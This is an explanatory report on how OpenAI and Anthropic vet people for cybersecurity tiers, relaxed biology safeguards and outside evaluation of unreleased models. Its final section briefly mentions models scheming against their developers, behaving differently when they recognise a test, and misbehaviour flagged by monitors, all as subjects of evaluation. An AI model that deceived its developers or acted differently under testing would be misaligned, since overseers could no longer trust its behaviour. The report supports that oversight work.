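Individuals apply for Blue on OpenAI's website. They must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and pass an identity check. They also have to turn on Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways of signing in. One must be a physical security key that supports the FIDO2 login standard.

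OpenAI requires the exact model of hardware key to have a current FIDO2 certification. The login credential must stay on the key, so a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. OpenAI checks the model during registration by verifying signed information that the key sends. TrustKey's T110 and T120 do not currently qualify. OpenAI first gave individuals until 1 September to adopt hardware keys, but existing users eventually had until 1 October.

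Anyone who later turns off Advanced Account Security can lose access and have to repeat the identity check. Support staff can't bypass the security settings, so a user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may permanently lose the whole account. It therefore makes sense to register a second key.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for organisations. The owner of the organisation's ChatGPT workspace or API account applies for Blue. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security capabilities and the defensive work it wants to do. Persona may then email the organisation's contact to verify the business. OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself.

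The owner asks about the Red tier through the organisation's OpenAI account representative. Red requires a separate decision, and the organisation must enforce single sign-on wherever it uses Red. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, needs another approval. By default, an organisation that uses the model through the API must also register the internet addresses its requests come from.

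Unlike Anthropic's evidence lists, OpenAI's application guidance doesn't name any certifications, accreditations or vulnerability credits that would qualify an organisation for Red. An applicant can prepare the same documents for OpenAI, but can't know in advance which ones it will accept.

### What the companies check and what they take on trust

Anthropic prefers evidence that it can confirm without relying on the applicant. It asks for links to public registries, certification directories or credential issuers' pages, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. If no public link exists, the applicant uploads the full, dated document. The name on the evidence has to match that of the person or organisation under review.

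| How the company can check it | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Outside register or issuer | Business registration, certifications, CVE credits, FIRST membership, accreditations, sector listings | Business verification through Persona |
| Document from the applicant | Photo ID, audit reports, redacted test reports, statements of work | Photo ID for individuals |
| Technical check | API key settings and user limits | Hardware security key, registered internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber |
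| Applicant's word | Background checks, control of devices, network restrictions, advance approval of tests | That the work is lawful and that the owner of the system has authorised it |

The first row lists items that an outside source could confirm, but neither company promises to look up every one, and OpenAI does not explain which records Persona uses. Some of the documents in the second row are weak evidence on their own. For example, an applicant writes its own redacted test report, and the redactions may hide the details a reviewer would need to confirm the report with the client.

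Technical checks are more reliable because they continue after approval. In Anthropic's API console, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements, so an organisation that has promised to get rid of long-lived keys can't simply keep using them there. No similar mechanism confirms that the organisation ran background checks on its staff.

The companies mostly trust that a system's owner has permitted a test. An in-house team confirms to Anthropic that the right person approves each test in advance. A smaller firm may submit a statement of work, but that shows permission for only one past job. Only Specialized applicants have to show their authority to test a type of system. OpenAI requires explicit authorisation for every system a user tests, but its published rules do not require anyone to submit that authorisation before each test. If someone passes vetting and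 then attacks a system without permission, the company has to detect the attack through monitoring.

### Three applicants compared

Three hypothetical researchers all do legitimate work: an independent bug hunter, a university security group, and a two-year-old testing firm with no public vulnerability credit, accreditation or FIRST membership.

| Applicant | Highest Anthropic tier | Highest OpenAI tier |
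|---|---|---|
| Independent bug hunter | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Two-year-old testing firm | Red Team Access, with a second approval for client work | Daybreak Red for internal work; client work needs the partner programme |
| University security group | Defense Access, or Red Team Access if the university has the right proof | Daybreak Blue; eligibility for Red is unclear |

**The bug hunter** looks for flaws in companies' products and reports them for a reward. Anthropic requires a paid account, her photo ID, a description of her work and possibly a selfie. She doesn't need a certification or a record of past discoveries. If she links to a bug bounty profile, it should be public. Anthropic counts independent bug bounty research as internal use if she follows the rules of each bounty programme and isn't working for a client. OpenAI requires a paid plan, the identity check and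 a qualifying hardware key.

Both companies cap an individual researcher's access, however skilled she is. Defense Access lets her confirm that a vulnerability is real, but Anthropic reserves exploit development for the Red Team tier. If she runs a consultancy with a recent CVE credit in its own name, she could apply as a testing firm instead. She would have to attest to the same controls as a larger business, including background checks and network restrictions.

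**The testing firm** can qualify for Red Team Access as a smaller firm. It has existed for more than the required year. It also needs its registration, a public page about its services, two certified testers and one redacted record or client reference from the past 12 months, and it must attest to the security controls. Without a second certified tester, it can still get Defense Access, because Anthropic grants applicants a lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of their application. The firm would need authority to test critical systems to get Specialized Access.

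Red Team Access covers only a firm's internal work. To test clients' systems, the firm must submit a second application to Anthropic, usually to run a managed service. It must explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and name a security contact and a company officer who signs off. The firm's staff must review everything before delivery, and clients cannot prompt Claude or see its raw output. Anthropic can remove a firm from the programme for serving clients without this approval.

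At OpenAI, the owner of the firm's account applies for Blue, completes any business verification and asks an account representative about Red. A small firm may not have a representative yet, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee access. Even with Red, OpenAI excludes "externally offered security services", so a client's permission to test its systems is not enough. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, members of the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program can use the models in managed services and customer engagements. Joining that programme therefore matters more than getting Red for a company that relies on client work, but OpenAI describes it as a controlled rollout for which it is gathering interest.

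**The university group** applies to Anthropic as an organisation, because Anthropic counts universities as organisations. Defense Access requires the university's legal details, the applicant's identity, a description of the research and the two basic security controls. A professor could also apply as an individual, but that approval would not cover students.

Red Team Access is harder because Anthropic's evidence lists have no category for academic research. The nearest match is an in-house red team. The group's papers and conference talks would count as proof of its expertise, so its members may not need certifications. But the university also has to prove that it has a security programme, with evidence such as an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a year-old paid bug bounty. This proof depends on the university's central IT department, so an excellent research group can fail because its university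 has none of the accepted documents. Background checks and university-controlled devices may also be difficult for a lab where students come and go and use their own laptops. Anthropic intends the tier for teams "whose core work is offensive", which may not describe a group that mostly studies defences.

At OpenAI, the owner of the university's workspace or API account can apply for Blue. Red is open to "business and enterprise organizations", and OpenAI does not specify whether a university counts, so the group should ask before planning research around GPT-5.6 Cyber. Group members who apply as individuals may need personal accounts, because Advanced Account Security isn't available on accounts that an organisation manages or that use a domain it has claimed with OpenAI. If the university has claimed its email domain, they couldn't use a university address, which is often the easiest way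 for an academic to show where they work.

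## What must biologists and their institutions prove?

A biologist who wants fewer refusals usually needs an institution to support the application, whereas an independent bug hunter can get into the defensive tiers of the cybersecurity programmes with little more than a photo ID. OpenAI asks the institution to show that the applicant may act on its behalf, that the research fits its mission and that it controls who uses the model. OpenAI does not list a biosafety committee's approval among the requirements for its main biology programmes. Anthropic's programme for life scientists was an invitation-only beta in September 2026, and the company has published little about what applicants must provide. The OpenAI rules described here are as of early December.

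### Why companies approve institutions

OpenAI says in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* that its checks help separate "credible, well-governed life-sciences users" from people without a legitimate scientific need. An individual can prove their identity and qualifications, but good governance is mostly a property of organisations, because it depends on people who approve projects, control logins and investigate complaints.

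OpenAI judges applicants for its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, in a similar way. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) sets three conditions: the organisation must do legitimate research that benefits the public, have procedures to govern its work and prevent misuse, and let only approved people use the model, on a secure system. A lone researcher could meet the first condition as easily as a drug company, but the other two are written for an organisation with compliance procedures and a managed computer system.

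An institution can also sign a contract, pay damages and discipline its staff. Anthropic accepts individuals in cybersecurity, but its sign-up page for the life sciences refers only to organisations. OpenAI's biology programmes are for organisations, labs or research teams.

This approach has two weaknesses. An employer's good reputation is weak evidence of each employee's intentions, so a malicious postdoc can look the same as an honest one. The approach also suits laboratory work better than computational work. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the model as best suited to bioinformaticians, computational biologists and early discovery biologists. Many in the first two groups need only a computer and public data, so an independent researcher could do the same legitimate work as a company employee but have no organisation to apply through.

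### Trusted Access for Biology Research

This programme covers OpenAI's mainline models, the general-purpose ones that it also offers to other customers. OpenAI lists four requirements:

- an accurate and complete application
- verifiable identity, affiliation and authority to apply for the organisation or the proposed users
- a biology research purpose consistent with the institution's mission
- willingness to provide more documents or explanations, both before approval and for as long as access lasts

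Authority to apply may be the hardest of these for an academic to prove. The person who signs must declare that they can bind the institution and have obtained "all internal approvals required to pursue the Program". The application's legal terms include a promise to cover some of OpenAI's costs if something goes wrong. A professor who runs a lab usually can't agree to such terms on the university's behalf, so it makes sense to involve the contracts office before starting the form.

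A vaccine institute can meet the mission requirement more easily than an advertising agency can, but organizations without laboratories can meet it too. The approved uses include clinical and public-health work, regulatory compliance, supervised scientific education and "life-sciences diligence", which probably means investigating a biotech company before investing in it or buying it.

Approval covers only the activities described in the application, and the institution must have authorised them. If a lab that applied to work on diagnostics later moves into vaccine design, it should tell OpenAI before using the programme for the new work. The institution must report material changes to its application, and failing to do so is a material breach of both the biology terms and its main agreement with OpenAI. An outdated application could therefore cause problems for others at the institution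 who use OpenAI's services for unrelated work.

### Insider risk, incidents and liability

Checking the institution doesn't deal with the malicious postdoc, so OpenAI also asks about the institution's controls over its own staff. The person applying attests to these on the institution's behalf:

- misconduct policies and ways to report problems, such as anonymous reporting
- baseline insider-risk controls, such as regular reviews of who has access, separation of duties for people with special privileges, and background checks "where appropriate"
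- a named person who leads the monitoring of insider threats and oversees use of the programme

Separation of duties means, for example, that the person who hands out accounts isn't the only one who reviews how people use them. A large drug company probably has such controls already. In a five-person start-up, the founder might be the applicant, the account administrator and the insider-threat lead, with nobody else to oversee the founder. The wording on background checks gives institutions some discretion, whereas Anthropic requires such checks for its Red Team tier for cybersecurity.

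OpenAI takes the institution's word for these controls unless it uses its right to ask for documents. Still, requiring a named lead gives OpenAI someone to call and forces the institution to decide who is responsible before an incident happens.

The institution must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual unauthorised access, misuse or compromise of its access, or any violation of the terms. A university that suspects misuse can't wait for a misconduct inquiry, which might take months. If a student lends a colleague a login on a Friday evening, the university might have to report it over the weekend. Whoever leads the monitoring therefore needs a deputy, and lab members need a way to reach them outside office hours.

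The indemnity clause requires the institution to cover OpenAI's liabilities, damages and costs, including reasonable legal fees, if someone uses the approved login credentials in violation of the terms and a third party is owed money as a result. The clause covers "any use" of the credentials and is not limited to authorised staff, so it may extend to someone who steals a password. OpenAI exempts government entities that the law prohibits from accepting such a clause. Some public universities may qualify, but their lawyers would need to determine that.

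Indemnification gives institutions a financial reason to supervise their users, and they are better placed than OpenAI to do so. It works less well for the worst outcomes, since no small biotech company could pay for the damage from an epidemic. A careful small company may also decide the risk is too great and not apply.

After approval, OpenAI can still suspend or end access without a refund, or add conditions, whenever it considers this necessary for safety, security or its business. It can also change the terms by posting a new version. Continued use counts as acceptance, but the changes aren't retroactive. A lab planning a three-year study should have a way to finish the work without the programme.

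OpenAI also has an older route, described in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Selected institutions that have service agreements with the company can request an application through their account representative. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. Approved users get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the models still block material associated with weaponisation or "other acute risks". OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

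### GPT-Rosalind's two tiers

An organisation that wants OpenAI's most capable biology models has to apply separately for GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI tested the first version on predicting the function of RNA sequences and designing new ones, using unpublished data from the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics. It compared the model's scores with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of the experts for prediction and around the 84th for design. The best of ten overstates how well the model typically performs, but the result helps explain why OpenAI vets this model's users separately.

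When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026, it accepted only qualified Enterprise customers in the United States. On 11 September it opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide. They now need both an Enterprise or Business agreement and approval to use the model.

OpenAI divides access into two tiers, Discovery and Research. Discovery is for everyday scientific work, such as reviewing literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. Research is for "frontier biological work". It includes GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited set of approved organisations, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation with Discovery access needs another review to move up to Research.

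Discovery users get stricter monitoring than Research users, even though Discovery work is more routine. OpenAI appears to vet organisations more before allowing riskier work, and to rely more on monitoring when it has vetted them less. That is reasonable if the extra vetting is thorough, but OpenAI doesn't publish the criteria that separate the two tiers.

Any verified member with authority to represent the organisation can start an application. The steps are:

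1. Sign in with an account associated with the organisation and complete the organisational verification.
2. Describe the research and the intended use.
3. Review the data-handling options and the statements that accompany the application, then submit it.
4. After OpenAI's review, have a verified owner or administrator accept the terms, acknowledge the prices and authorise activation.

A scientist can therefore do most of the process but can't complete it without someone who runs the organisation's account. An administrator then has to give the right people permission to use the model, because joining the organisation's workspace doesn't give them access. In Enterprise workspaces, GPT-6 Rosalind Research also starts with a two-week preview for administrators, during which it is off by default.

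Both tiers cover internal work by authorised staff. An approved company can't put GPT-Rosalind inside a product for its customers or let outside users reach it through an agent or service. API access needs separate approval and is also limited to internal tools and research.

Researchers who don't qualify can still use some of the related software. Rosalind Workbench, a workspace for viewing and analysing biological data, does not require access to the model. OpenAI's Life Sciences Research plugin connects its mainline models to more than 50 public databases and biology tools. Both leave the mainline models' safeguards in place, but they may be enough for someone who mostly needs to search literature or process sequencing data.

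### Options for university labs

Labs at US universities can apply through the Rosalind Academic Plan, which includes free seats. The principal investigator or a designated lab lead applies and later controls who belongs to the lab's workspace. If the university already has an Enterprise agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI tells the lab to request access through that agreement instead. The first step is to ask the university's administrator which agreement applies.

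The plan has its own eligibility and verification requirements, so a lab that already has ChatGPT Edu (the subscription for universities) or the free ChatGPT seats for academic researchers must still apply. One lab's approval does not cover everyone else with an email address from the same university.

The plan does not include API access or API credits, which matters to a lab that wants its own software to send the model thousands of sequences. The security and privacy arrangements in OpenAI's Enterprise agreements also do not automatically apply, so a group that works with patients' genetic data should check the plan's terms with its university before uploading anything.

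A lab in Germany with the same project would have fewer options. It couldn't use the Academic Plan, but its university could request paid access to GPT-Rosalind under an Enterprise or Business agreement. The lab could also apply for Trusted Access for Biology Research if the mainline models are good enough for the project. If the project is about biodefence, another option is free and open to applicants worldwide.

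### The Rosalind Biodefense Program

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced sponsored access for teams that build defences against natural or deliberate outbreaks. One of the first participants was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which develops software to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The company wants to catch dangerous orders even when a new design doesn't match a known pathogen.

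OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* assesses projects in much more detail than the other routes do, and its application resembles one for a research grant. Applicants explain who is involved, what they will do, when and where they will do it, why it matters, and how they will share the results. They also provide a budget that shows what they could achieve with different amounts of support. Academic, nonprofit and government-affiliated teams can apply, as can small and medium-sized companies.

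The form has these headings after the applicant's details:

- Project Information
- Requested Support
- Responsible Use & Biosecurity
- Security & Access Controls
- Team & Organizational Readiness

The application allows two answers of up to 2,500 characters each under the biosecurity heading and one under the security heading. Each answer can be roughly 400 words, which is enough to describe a lab's procedures. A strong applicant would probably name the people with access, explain how the team will store sensitive outputs, and identify any results the team would not publish.

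OpenAI wants projects to be licensed or distributed for "maximal public benefit and sharing" and gives priority to teams with a clear plan for this. Sharing everything could be difficult, because a full report on a DNA-screening tool, for example, might also show which dangerous sequences the tool misses. An applicant in this position could offer to publish the software and overall results while limiting access to the list of failures.

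OpenAI reviews proposals on a rolling basis. It doesn't give detailed feedback on rejected ones, but teams can submit a revised version if they identify it as a revision.

Government bodies have a separate route. OpenAI extended access to selected US government and allied partners with approved public-health and biodefence missions. It has worked with organisations including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development.

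### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic took longer to offer biologists a way around its filters. On 27 August 2026 it announced that it was working "in partnership with the US government" on a programme for life-sciences professionals to use its Mythos models, and that it had enrolled the first participants.

By early September this had become the Life Sciences Verification Program. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide dated 5 September from the life-sciences consultancy IntuitionLabs, describes it as an "invite-only beta" with reduced biology safeguards for advanced researchers. The guide notes that an organisation can't get this access by paying more and that Anthropic has described the vetting only at a high level.

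The programme relaxes the biology filters used on the public Fable models, and approved researchers would probably notice the difference most in virology, toxicology and molecular design. IntuitionLabs reports that Anthropic's safeguards refused 94.2% of hazardous prompts in a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. When Anthropic relaxes these safeguards for a lab, it has to rely partly on vetting to prevent misuse.

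Some filtering remains after approval. IntuitionLabs reports that Mythos 5.1 runs classifiers that cover the same categories as Fable 5's, including requests that could enable biological harm, "such as dangerous lab methods". The guide also quotes Microsoft's description of Mythos 5.1 as having "full cyber and bio capabilities". Both can be true, because a filter may block a question that the model could answer.

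Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains how approvals work across its verification programmes. An administrator or owner of the organisation's account applies through an online Verification Portal, which shows the programmes available to that organisation. If Anthropic approves, it issues the organisation a grant, which an administrator assigns to particular workspaces. Some programmes can't use the default workspace, so a lab may need a new one containing only the approved people. A professor without administrator rights would need help from whoever manages the university's account.

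The US government's role is less clear in biology than in cybersecurity, where Anthropic reviews each application for the highest tier with the government. Anthropic described a partnership with the government to establish the biology programme, but did not say whether officials would review individual applicants or could reject them. Foreign institutions therefore can't tell whether their nationality would count against them.

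Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access* now says that the company is expanding its verification programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences. People can sign up to be notified if their organisation may be eligible. The page lists no required documents or criteria, so signing up registers interest but is not a full application. An interested lab can also ask its account administrator to check the Verification Portal.

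### How the programmes compare

In this table, "not stated" means that the company's public page for the programme does not give the information.

| Programme | What the company approves | Evidence of biosafety oversight | Duration | What remains off limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | An organisation, for the activities in its application | The institution must have authorised the research; OpenAI can ask for more documents | No fixed term stated; OpenAI can suspend access | Activities outside the approved application |
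| OpenAI Life Science Research Special Access Program | A selected institution with a service agreement | OpenAI considers biosafety and security controls | Not stated | Weaponisation and other acute risks |
| GPT-Rosalind Discovery and Research | An organisation and its approved users | Governance, compliance and misuse-prevention controls | Not stated | Customer-facing products and access for outsiders |
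| Rosalind Academic Plan | A lab at a US university | Set by the plan's own verification requirements | Set by the plan's own terms | Access for outsiders; the plan also excludes the API |
| Rosalind Biodefense Program | A team's project | Written answers on responsible use and biosecurity | Not stated | Specific prohibitions not stated; projects must be defensive |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | An organisation | Not stated | Not stated | Some requests that could enable biological harm, according to IntuitionLabs |

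### Is a biosafety committee's approval required?

OpenAI asks about oversight but does not list a committee's approval as a condition in its main programmes, whether among the four requirements for Trusted Access for Biology Research, the steps for an institutional GPT-Rosalind application or the materials for a biodefence proposal. In its older special access programme, OpenAI considers biosafety controls among several factors. The Academic Plan has separate requirements. Anthropic has not publicly listed any biosafety documents for its programme.

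A biosafety committee's decision can still matter indirectly, because Trusted Access for Biology Research covers only work that the institution has authorised. If a university requires the committee to approve an experiment, it has presumably not authorised the experiment until the committee agrees. An applicant who describes the experiment as authorised before then could be giving OpenAI false information, which breaches the terms.

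Requiring a committee letter from everyone would cause problems, because these committees review laboratory work with hazardous or engineered biological material, and a bioinformatician who analyses published genomes may have nothing for them to approve. The range of work they review may widen in the United States, where NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending its biosafety guidelines to all biohazards and strengthening the committees' role. The federal policy described in NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* explicitly prohibits some high-risk research, whatever a company or committee decides.

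A letter could show that the institution knows about a project and has reviewed the planned laboratory work, but not that the researcher's questions to the model will stay within that project. The committee may also have approved the work before anyone planned to use AI.

The letter is still worth having ready, because OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time. A lab can prepare the committee's approval, with its scope and expiry date, and check that it describes the research the same way as the AI application. For purely computational work, a short note from the institution's biosafety office explaining why the work needs no review could serve the same purpose.

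## How are outside evaluators chosen for models that are not yet public?

The company that owns an unreleased model usually chooses which outside evaluators to invite and gives them access under contract. There is no general application like those for credits or reduced safeguards. A few specialist organisations get much deeper access than other outside evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, were getting access similar to that of its own staff. A month later OpenAI announced narrower agreements with METR and three other organisations.

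### Routes to an unreleased model

Most outside testing goes to specialist evaluators. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the testers of its o3 model, along with the US and British government institutes. Testers received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and release candidates.

Pre-release tests can be short. METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to assess Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Apollo Research had only three days with a near-final version of an OpenAI Astra model and called its results weak evidence (*Scheming research*).

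The companies describe good evaluators in general terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for expertise, including knowledge of how tests can go wrong, and independence, with no equity in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) asks for specialised expertise, stable funding and methodological rigour. An organisation can't tell from these descriptions whether it would be invited.

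Government institutes test models under agreements with the companies. In August 2024 the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Both companies also work with Britain's AI Security Institute. A government can choose its own testers, but they still need the company to give them the right version of the model and enough information. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the British institute could not verify the final safeguards when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claims about them.

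OpenAI also recruits individual experts. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, it invited a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model. They scored how much the answers would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI did not explain how it found the panel members. In September 2023, by contrast, it took applications for a network of paid expert testers and asked for relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest.

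A researcher with no invitation can try to work with someone at the company. Before Apollo Research got its current agreement, it had worked with OpenAI on joint projects studying how the risk of scheming (a model covertly working against its developers) changes during training. Fellowships, in which company researchers mentor outsiders, can help build such a relationship. They often have open applications, but a place doesn't guarantee access to unreleased models.

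### Contracts and security checks

Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement before OpenAI gives them confidential information. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, this information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the work a tester produces with them and the terms of the agreement. Testers also need written approval before they publish. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit the company to those two reasons for refusing.

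OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in subsidised use of its models, though some decline payment. Payment never depends on the results. METR took no payment for the Mythos 5.1 test. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

The companies also have to trust an evaluator's security. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). In March 2026, attackers stole a METR API key and used a substantial amount of credits, and in May, attackers probed its public servers and tried to reach internal data. The stolen key worked only for public models, and METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

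For its newest agreements, OpenAI also checks the people involved. It must approve each member of the team from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally limit how soon someone can move between an evaluator and the company it evaluates.

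### METR's team at Anthropic

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Anthropic went further in September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic announced on 15 October that the work had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace, and can use internal tools.

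Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Its other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

Two reports from 5 November illustrate how these redaction rights work in practice. Both came from a high-access assessment in which METR saw extensive non-public data. The first, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence was redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could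 and could not discuss.

The second report shows that METR could disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions in the first report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders can't check much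 of the evidence for that estimate, so their confidence in it depends largely on how far they trust METR.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are more limited. They are with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Assessors can get unreleased checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff, depending on what each project needs.

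| Agreement | Team and time | What the evaluators examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, ongoing | Risks of building and using the models | Its findings, with redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff, four months | Whether models work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Its findings, with redactions |
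| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Findings as the work progresses |

For METR's first project at OpenAI, the company chose the subject, its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but METR sets its own priorities within that run. It can test checkpoints and read records of misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. OpenAI has only preliminarily agreed to the second assessment.

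Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but an evaluator that OpenAI might want to buy has a potential conflict of interest.

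The most detailed terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which states that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and read raw chains of thought, selected tests and many past transcripts. OpenAI decides on any request for further access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

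Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If it can't resolve a dispute with its contact at OpenAI, it can go to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but he praises its choice of partners and notes that the programme is voluntary.

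### Redactions, delays and ending the work

Both companies can remove confidential information from reports, and the evaluators can explain whether the redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI can't ask Apollo Research to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but it can remove the supporting evidence. Readers might then learn that Apollo Research found a serious problem without seeing the evidence for it.

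Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public will therefore learn nothing directly from its work on the internal model, even if Transluce finds something alarming.

The other restriction is that Apollo Research can publish what it learns from OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo Research finds no record of it, the report can't include the claim. Apollo Research may still disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions.

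OpenAI can also ask for publication delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the company published seven principles for outside assessors in September, it wanted time to fix findings before publication. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. It is harder to justify when a finding bears on whether OpenAI should release a model next week, because the warning could come too late to affect the decision.

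All these arrangements are voluntary. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo Research's lasts four months, so OpenAI can end its cooperation with either by not agreeing to another project. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Anthropic has promised METR ongoing access, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

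### When the company picks its examiners

An evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to avoid upsetting the company, so the company can benefit without demanding a favourable report. The company can also invite organisations whose methods and opinions it already likes, and leave out harsher critics.

Gyges believes METR would fail the independence rules for accountants. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff to check a company as large as Anthropic.

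METR has some protection against financial pressure. It is funded mostly by donations, takes no funding from AI companies and rejects donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use a significant amount of free model usage from the companies for both engineering and evaluations. Its public disagreement with Anthropic over the July models is better evidence of independence than any policy. But that disagreement was about an early warning threshold, and METR agreed that the overall risk was low. No published case yet shows what happens when METR concludes that Anthropic should stop a valuable project.

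Companies have practical reasons to choose evaluators themselves. Anthropic argues that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors, and that details about its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. An evaluator with poor security could leak an unreleased model or the methods behind it. Embedded work also takes up staff time, because researchers and engineers have to explain their systems, so a company can probably host only a few teams.

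Deep access makes the selection problem worse, but shallow access also has serious limits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing the final model is not enough, because a dangerous model could cause harm inside the company long before release and because safety also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. An outsider with a public API key can't examine most of this, however independent they are.

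### Alternatives to company selection

Some proposals would leave the choice with the company but make the results easier to judge. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove in public reports. This would make it harder for a company to steer the work towards easy questions, at least if the claims cover the most important risks. Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers can see what limited its work.

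Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face and lead author of the GPT-2 report on staged release, stresses that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Redacting the methods would be especially damaging, because other researchers can't repeat a test without knowing what the evaluators did.

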